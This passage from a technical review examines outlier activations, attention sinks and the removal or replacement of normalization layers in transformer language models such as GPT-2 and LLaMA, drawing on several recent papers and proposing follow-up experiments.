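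The learned multipliers let the model enlarge a coordinate just before the division, so the stream doesn't need a large value. In a larger model with 24.6 billion parameters, the outlier had moved from the activations into the weights, where one multiplier reached 7.19 while the gain after the division was only 0.06 for the same coordinate.

The learned gate after RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from the normalized vector. It lowered the loss from 1.957 to 1.951 in a model with the same total number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues also tried a gate that multiplies the whole vector by a single number. This gate reduced the outliers about as much, but the loss stayed close to that of the model without a gate. An outlier can also provide a single factor per token, so this result is good evidence that models use outliers for rescaling.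 It also suggests that the lower loss comes from adjusting coordinates separately, which an outlier can't do.

Results with different activation functions also fit this account. Replacing SwiGLU with a version whose gate can't exceed 1 reduced the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. Once the model had gates on both attention and normalization, the bounded version had a slightly lower loss than SwiGLU (1.948 against 1.951). Part of SwiGLU's usual advantage may therefore be that it produces outliers easily.

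Smaller outliers make it easier to run a model in 4-bit arithmetic, which allows only 16 possible values. If those values have to cover a range that includes an outlier, many ordinary numbers round to zero. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the gate after RMSNorm raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8. Converting to 4 bits lowered the score by 1.2 points with the gate and 1.5 without it.

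### Whether the outliers are essential

Qiu and colleagues call outlier-driven rescaling essential for training. Sun and colleagues find that massive activations and sinks can each be suppressed without making the model worse. They conclude that the two occur together because of the architecture, not because the model needs them to.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than these conclusions do. Capping the stream removes the outliers without replacing them, whereas an extra normalization or a gate makes the model need them less. Qiu and colleagues' gates reduce the outliers and improve the loss, so their evidence also indicates that a model can do without very large values, though they consider the rescaling essential.

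The effects are also small. Sun and colleagues report perplexity to one decimal place, and a loss increase of 0.006 would only raise perplexity from 10.1 to 10.16. Their experiments could easily miss loss increases of the size that Qiu and colleagues measure with a cap of 1,000. Both papers give one result per setting, so it is unclear how much of a difference this small is due to chance.

A smaller outlier can still cause this rescaling. If the other 4,095 coordinates of a vector were each about 1 in size, a single coordinate of 520 would make up 98.5 percent of the vector's squared length, and one of 92 about two thirds. The models with extra normalization may therefore still shrink the rest of the vector on some tokens, even though their outliers are smaller. Sun and colleagues show that values in the thousands are unnecessary, but they don't show that the rescaling is unnecessary.

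The results conflict on one point, the effect of replacing normalization with a tanh. This did not hurt performance in Sun and colleagues' models, but it raised the loss by 0.259 in Qiu and colleagues' models.

### Why the values get so large

Once an outlier dominates a vector, making it larger changes almost nothing in the forward pass. For example, if the first coordinate of a four-dimensional vector is much larger than the rest, RMSNorm maps it to about 2 whether it starts at 1,000 or 4,000. When Sun and colleagues trained without weight decay, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but fewer heads had attention sinks and perplexity was slightly worse.

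Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass, where training computes gradients. If token t gives token s an attention weight of aₜₛ, and gₜ is the gradient at token t's attention output, then the gradient at token s's value vector is

Σ aₜₛ gₜ

summed over token s itself and all later tokens. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each give the first token 40 percent of their attention, and their gradients are the same. The first token's value then receives 400 times one token's gradient. A token that gets a thousandth of the attention from each of them receives only one times that gradient.

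RMSNorm's derivative contains a factor of 1/r, so a large scale shrinks this gradient before it reaches the residual stream. Chen and colleagues propose that massive activations grow because they limit the gradient in this way. They measured gradients at the normalized input to attention, both in their own models and in pretrained ones such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions. In their own models, the gradient in the residual stream changed little across most attention sublayers, as expected if the large scale offset the excess.

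They tested the idea by shrinking the excess gradient in another way. They multiplied every value vector v by

|v|² / (|v|² + C)

where C is a learned constant. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so the factor is smallest for them, and it reduces their gradients most. In a 0.3-billion-parameter model, the typical ratio between the first token's gradient and the average fell from about 40 to 5.6. Massive activations shrank considerably, while the sinks remained.

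The factor also shortens the value vectors in the forward pass, which could have caused the change. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control in which the factor applied only to the gradients. Massive activations still shrank in the control, and most sinks remained. The control's forward pass computes the same function of its weights as the ordinary model's, so heads with this architecture can have sinks without extreme activations. They ran the control only at 0.3 billion parameters, though the full version also worked at 1 billion. They don't rule out other influences, such as the optimizer or the data.

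A trained model computes no gradients during inference. If this account is right, much of the size of massive activations is left over from training, and inference only requires a vector that is recognizable after normalization.

The gradient account explains why massive activations grow but not why they stop growing. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, find that weight decay limits their growth. They took a small model near the point in training where its activations peaked and continued training with and without weight decay. The median size of the sink token's coordinates kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11 percent with it, even at a constant learning rate.

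The peak size of a massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. This scaling would follow if the optimizer's upward push on the weights fell as c/m, where m is the size of the activation and c is a constant, while the opposing effect of weight decay grew as λm. The two are equal when m = √(c/λ). This balance doesn't explain why the activation later shrank, because the weights that produce it kept growing as it did.

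McClendon and colleagues also show that the largest coordinates vary between training runs. Three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds have no coordinate in common among their three largest. In the copy they followed most closely, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55 percent at step 16,000 to 99 percent at the end of training.

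In their 51-million-parameter model, removing the largest coordinate changed the token's scale by only about 5 percent. Whichever large coordinate they removed, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the scale. This fits the formula for RMSNorm's derivative, which contains the scale of the whole vector, not the size of its largest entry. As in Qiu and colleagues' models, the LayerNorm gains were lower on large coordinates, but the difference was much smaller. The eight largest coordinates had gains of about 0.65 to 0.84, compared with a typical gain of 1.25.

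Because several coordinates serve the same function, removing one at a time understates their importance. In Pythia-410M at step 16,000, removing any one of the three coordinates reduced average attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, while removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate reductions.

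## What it shows that normalization can be removed after training

In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) removed normalization from GPT-2 Small after training, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. How much we can infer about the original models from these results depends on how much fine-tuning changed the models.

### One normalization at a time

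The replacement keeps every part of LayerNorm except the per-token scale. It divides every token's centered vector by the same number σ̄, the average of σ over many tokens:

γ ⊙ (x − μ**1**) / σ̄ + β

Because σ̄ is fixed, the whole operation folds into the next weight matrix, but the inputs to the next sublayer no longer have equal lengths. If σ̄ is 10, the input for a token with a scale of 8 is 20 percent shorter than it was with normalization, and the input for a first token with a scale of 90 is nine times as long.

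Heimersheim found that making this change everywhere at once either left the loss undefined or kept it far above 20. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8. Baroni and colleagues therefore work through the model gradually:

1. Fine-tune the model for 20 to 50 steps on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, with normalization still in place.
2. Replace the normalization before the first layer's MLP, using the current average scale. Fine-tune for a few steps, then move on to the next layer's MLP.
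3. Go through the layers again for the normalization that feeds the queries and keys, and once more for the one that feeds the values. (In GPT-2 these are a single LayerNorm, but splitting it makes the process more stable.)
4. Replace the final normalization and continue fine-tuning.

Removing normalization from GPT-2 Small takes 37 replacements, two or three training steps apart, with about half a million tokens per step. The last replacement comes at step 104 of 300, and the whole run takes 1.5 GPU-hours. GPT-2 XL needs 145 replacements, 800 steps and 26 GPU-hours.

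The loss usually jumps after a replacement and then recovers. Replacing the normalizations for the values takes the most care. In some runs, Baroni and colleagues could replace the normalizations for the MLPs, or for the queries and keys, in all layers at once, but those for the values always needed gaps between replacements. This may be because an oversized value goes straight into the residual stream, while an oversized query or key only changes attention weights that still sum to one.

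Tokens with unusually large scales need special care. Heimersheim gave the first token and the end-of-text marker a larger constant of their own and withdrew these exceptions near the end. In a post about their work, Baroni and colleagues report that this withdrawal almost always caused a spike from which the loss never recovered. They instead added a penalty to the loss:

λ (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is a token's scale at the final normalization, and σ̂ is the average scale, excluding the first token and end-of-text markers. If σ̂ is 10, the penalty is 4λ for a token with a scale of 12 and 6,400λ for one with a scale of 90, so it affects outliers almost entirely. An earlier version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

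### What removal costs

Fine-tuning changes the loss even when normalization stays in place, so Baroni and colleagues also trained control models for the same number of steps with their LayerNorms intact. They measured the loss on OpenWebText and on the Pile, a more varied collection of text, from which they removed sequences containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText: original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: original | Control | Without LayerNorm |
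|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, every model without LayerNorm has a lower loss than the original, but only because it has had extra training on that kind of text. Its loss is between 0.014 and 0.067 higher than that of the control, which was also fine-tuned but kept LayerNorm. On the filtered Pile, the original models have the lowest loss, and fine-tuning explains some of the increase in the models without LayerNorm. GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm has a loss 0.081 higher than the original, while the control's loss is 0.073 higher.

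Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap to the controls, but the gap stayed about the same. They concluded that LayerNorm provides a small, lasting benefit. In their post, they also mention other possible causes of the gap, including the loss of the entropy neurons and the removal procedure itself.

These differences are small but not negligible. Heimersheim's model without normalization had losses of 3.000 on OpenWebText and 2.900 on the Pile, against 2.966 and 2.850 for a control. He estimated that shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by 0.05. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of choosing the most sensible continuation, the model's accuracy was 29.5 percent, against 30.0 for the control. Guessing gives 25 percent, so we can't learn much from that test with a model this small.

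The results are worse on text that the fine-tuning data didn't cover. On the unfiltered Pile, the loss gap to the control grows with model size, from 0.034 in GPT-2 Small to 0.083 in Medium and 0.127 in Large. On the filtered version, the gap for GPT-2 Large is only 0.009, so rare tokens seem to cause most of it. GPT-2 XL without normalization has an average loss of 130.2, but its median loss is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. The high average comes from three of the 10,000 sequences, which contain odd control characters and have single-token losses in the millions.

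### Tapering every layer together

Kanavalau and colleagues found that the layers can go together if each normalization fades out slowly. They replace each one with a mixture:

g · (normalized vector) + (1 − g) · c · (unnormalized vector)

A single gate g controls all layers and falls smoothly from 1 to 0. Each layer has its own constant c, chosen just before the fading starts so that the two terms match as closely as possible. If the gains are all equal, c is the average scale divided by the average squared scale. If c is 0.1 and g is one half, a token whose scale is 8 is multiplied by the average of 1/8 and 1/10, as if its scale were 8.9. When g reaches 0, every token is multiplied by 0.1.

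They applied this to GPT-2 with nearly the same fine-tuning settings as Baroni and colleagues, both with the final normalization left in place and without it. This is how much higher the loss on OpenWebText was than the controls':

| Model | One at a time | Tapered, final one kept | All tapered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.004 | −0.001 |
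| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.051 |

Tapering works better than removing normalizations one at a time in GPT-2 Small and Large, but worse in XL. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL has a loss of 2.53 with the final normalization and 2.65 without it, compared with 2.47 for the control. Removing every normalization therefore does not necessarily cause the huge losses that Baroni and colleagues saw, though a different set of rare sequences might still produce them.

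Kanavalau and colleagues also trained small RMSNorm models, with 1 to 30 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They kept normalization fully active for the first 5 percent of training and gradually removed it over the rest. When they kept only the final normalization, the loss ended 0.7 to 1.5 percent higher than in ordinary models, averaged over six random seeds. When they removed all normalization, it ended 0.8 to 1.8 percent higher, excluding one failed run. The gap was smallest in the largest model, where the loss rose from 1.277 to 1.286 with the final normalization and to 1.287 without it.

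### Removal for the sake of proofs

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) had a different reason to remove normalization. It aimed to let a solver, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples, check claims about individual circuits in a model about the size of GPT-2 Small. LayerNorm's division and square root are hard for solvers to handle. The usual softmax and activation function are too, but this model already had simpler substitutes for both.

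Somani replaced all 25 LayerNorms over 3,400 steps of fine-tuning and then trained for another 1,600. The loss on OpenWebText rose by 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. That figure probably understates how much removal raises the loss, because the model with LayerNorm didn't get the 5,000 extra steps. GPT-2 Small's loss fell from 3.101 to 3.080 when its LayerNorms were removed, but it was 0.067 higher than the loss of a control fine-tuned with LayerNorm. Somani's model had already trained on OpenWebText, so more steps would probably have helped it less than they helped GPT-2. Still, its perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 57.2 to 52.5 during the removal, which suggests that the extra training did some good.

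Removing normalization after training raised the loss much less than training without it. Somani had also trained a model from scratch with a substitute for LayerNorm that is easier for solvers to handle, and its loss was 0.184 higher than the ordinary model's.

### Larger models

GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) appears to be the largest model from which anyone has removed all normalization after training. For RMSNorm, the largest are the 30-million-parameter models of Kanavalau and colleagues, who note that they did not test the extreme outliers found in modern language models. Baroni and colleagues adapted their method to the Pythia models but ran out of time. They may have had some success with Pythia since then. Slides for the 2026 conference version of their paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, list generalization "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)" as an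 open question.

Baroni and colleagues find it encouraging that the amount of data needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters. From GPT-2 Small to XL, the number of parameters increased twelvefold, while the number of fine-tuning steps increased less than threefold. But training also became less stable. GPT-2 Large and XL needed a lot of tuning. They also needed a running average of the scale, because the average over one small batch could be far off.

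### Replacing normalization with a tanh

A separate line of work trains models from scratch with a simpler function in place of normalization. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, use

γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single learned number per layer. The function acts on each coordinate separately. It is almost linear near zero and levels off at −1 and 1 before the gain.

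Zhu and colleagues got the idea from plotting the inputs of trained LayerNorms against the outputs. Many plots, especially in deeper layers, looked like a tanh curve, although LayerNorm treats the coordinates of any one token linearly. The curve appears because tokens with extreme values also have large scales. If one token has a scale of 1 and another a scale of 25, a coordinate of 1 in the first stays 1, while a coordinate of 50 in the second becomes 2. Each token contributes a straight line, and the lines that reach farthest out are the flattest. About 99 percent of the points lay in the nearly linear middle of the curve. Zhu and colleagues suspect that squashing the remaining 1 percent makes normalization important, and they note that no linear map could do this.

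They trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. With tanh in place of RMSNorm, the final training loss was 0.01 higher in the two smaller models and the same in the two larger ones. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched for a better function and chose erf, another S-shaped curve. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, validation loss was 2.94 with LayerNorm, 2.97 with tanh and 2.94 with erf. On the training data, LayerNorm still had the lowest loss.

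The search also tested what such a function needs. A vision transformer with a plain linear function in place of normalization failed to train, and so did one with a function that grows like x to the power of 2/3. Clipping the linear function to lie between −1 and 1 was enough to bring accuracy to about 82 percent, the same as with LayerNorm. Training from scratch therefore seems to require some limit on large values, at least in that model, whereas a finished GPT-2 can adapt to a purely linear map. (Very small language models can train without a limit. Baroni and colleagues mention one that Nabeshima trained with no normalization at all.)

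### Why the tanh results disagree

Qiu and colleagues got a much worse result with tanh in a 2-billion-parameter model. The gap shrank when they added gates, which let the model rescale its activations directly:

| Design | Loss with RMSNorm | Loss with tanh | Gap | Learning rate with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 1.964 | 2.216 | 0.252 | 0.0005 |
| Gated attention | 1.957 | 2.041 | 0.084 | 0.002 |
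| Gated attention, and a gate after each RMSNorm or tanh | 1.951 | 1.969 | 0.018 | 0.002 |

(The paper prints the first gap as 0.259, which is the distance from the gated model's 1.957.)

The proposed explanation is that a tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so an outlier can't rescale the others. The shrinking gap fits this explanation. But the gates also made training more stable and allowed a learning rate four times as high, which may account for some of the improvement.

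The explanation also doesn't account for the LLaMA models, which had no gates and lost almost nothing, but differences in the training recipe may. Zhu and colleagues added a learned multiplier after the embedding and adjusted the starting value of α, while the search Qiu and colleagues describe for their tanh models covers four learning rates. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports using the embedding multiplier to make a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA converge with tanh, and finding drastically worse performance with other initialization settings.

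The learning rate of the RMSNorm models could be just as important. Qiu and colleagues trained theirs at 0.0043, where the plain tanh model diverged. Zhu and colleagues followed the Llama 2 recipe, which uses 0.0003 or less. If one benefit of normalization is making high learning rates possible, a comparison at a low rate won't show it. Running both recipes on the same model would settle this, but nobody has done so yet.

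Baroni and colleagues cite the tanh models as confirmation that language models can work without LayerNorm. They are good evidence for that, but they never had normalization, so they aren't evidence of what other models do with it. A tanh also squashes extreme values, so these models keep a nonlinearity that the linearized GPT-2 models lack.

### Replaceable or unused

Heimersheim inferred from the low loss of the modified GPT-2 Small that LayerNorm does not play an important role in language modeling, and that linearizing it "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". Baroni and colleagues first made a stronger claim but softened it in the 2026 conference version and added "Small" to the title, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

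The problem with Heimersheim's inference is that the original and modified models have different weights. Heimersheim acknowledges in a footnote that without fine-tuning, GPT-2 "absolutely does not work" when its LayerNorms are linear. The experiments show only that a nearby set of weights gives almost the same loss without normalization, so the original weights may still have relied on it.

Fine-tuning also changes the token scales that normalization responds to. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, while in the version without LayerNorm it stays between 300 and 500. The penalty on uneven scales encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the penalty. Once all tokens have similar scales, dividing by the average is nearly the same as dividing by each token's own scale. Restoring normalization to such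 a model would change little, so the model's good performance doesn't show how much normalization was doing before fine-tuning.

Entropy neurons are a known use of normalization. They act through the final normalization in the original GPT-2 Medium and have no effect in the version without it. Yet that version's loss on OpenWebText is only 0.025 above the control's, so a model can evidently lose a real use of normalization without much effect on its average loss.

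However, the breakdown of the unmodified model is weak evidence that it computes anything with the scale. Later layers were trained on inputs of a standard length. If the first token's vector is nine times too long, every head that attends to it can produce the wrong output, even if the model never used the scale to represent anything. A model can also recover from the breakdown. In one of Heimersheim's early runs, all the normalizations except the last became linear at the same step, and the last followed 250 steps later. That model recovered to a loss of 3.130, about 0.14 above a control.

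The best argument for the near-linear view is that models need little further training to recover from the removal of normalization. GPT-2 Small trains on one to one and a half million tokens between replacements, and the whole procedure uses at most about 1 percent as much text as the original training. If normalization performed an intricate computation that took all of pretraining to learn, a model would be unlikely to rebuild it elsewhere so quickly. Anything the model failed to rebuild would lower the average loss by no more than the remaining gap, which is at most 0.067 on OpenWebText.

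The fact that normalization can be removed after training limits how much of the model's performance can require it. This rules out the strongest opposing view, that language models need normalization as one of their main nonlinearities. It is weaker evidence about whether normalization performs computations that are easy to replace, such as adjusting the model's confidence, which a model can learn to do by other means.

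The average can also hide large effects on a few tokens. If an ability matters for one token in a thousand, and losing it raises the loss on those tokens by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.01. That is less than the increase from removing normalization on OpenWebText at any of the four model sizes. Somani found a similar effect by accident, on the task of predicting whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation. Disabling the circuit selected for this task raised the model's perplexity from 24.7 to 25.5. This is an increase in loss of about 0.03, roughly the same as the increase from removing normalization in GPT-2 XL, but the model now got about 6 percent of the quotation marks wrong. Somani had already removed normalization, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of removing it, but it does show that a loss increase of 0.03 can hide noticeable damage to a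 specific ability.

In discussing linearization, Heimersheim also conflates two operations. Freezing the scale keeps each token's own value, while removal replaces it with one average for all tokens and prompts. Successful removal therefore doesn't show that freezing is valid.

### Experiments that would separate the two readings

The most direct test is to fix the scale at a single normalization, leave all the weights alone, and measure what happens. The loss spikes during removal give some idea of this, but by then fine-tuning has already altered the model. A clean version would try several substitutes for the true scale at each site:

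| Scale used at one site | What a small loss increase would mean |
|---|---|
| One average for all tokens | The site does not depend on differences in scale |
| One average for ordinary tokens, another for the first token and end-of-text markers | Only the outlier tokens need their own scale |
| An average for each position in the text | The scale matters, but not how it varies with content |

If all three raise the loss substantially, the model depends on how the scale varies with content. Normalization could still be only undoing differences in length that the model doesn't use, rather than contributing to the computation. To check, one could apply the test that Stolfo and colleagues used on entropy neurons to components in earlier layers. The test compares a component's effect when the scale is free to change with its effect when the scale is held fixed, so it would reveal any components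 that act mainly by changing the scale.

Another approach is to restrict what fine-tuning can change. If GPT-2 could recover by adjusting only the constants and gains, it would be hard to argue that the original weights relied on the per-token scale. If it needed changes throughout its attention layers and MLPs, those layers might be computing what normalization used to compute.

Somani's work on quotation marks shows why such controls matter. After replacing two attention heads with simple programs and retraining the model, Somani found that it could close quotations correctly even with both programs disabled. Most of this backup route existed before the retraining, since disabling the same two heads at that stage left 1,256 of 1,280 answers correct. Somani then froze all the other weights so that training could not create a new backup route. A similar audit of GPT-2 before and after normalization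 is removed could show whether fine-tuning builds a substitute for it or relies on a mechanism the model already had.

Researchers could also compare each model with its fine-tuned control on specific abilities instead of average loss. One test could use repeated passages, where entropy neurons are most active. Another could require looking up a distant earlier token, where differences in key length could misdirect attention. A third could use text with unusual characters, on which GPT-2 XL failed badly. Worse performance than the control on any of these tests would suggest that normalization contributes something that fine-tuning does not restore. Equal performance on all of them would support the near-linear view much more strongly than a small gap in average loss does.

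Llama-style models would be a harder test than GPT-2, because their first tokens have much more extreme activations and the later layers depend on normalization to turn these into a nearly constant input.
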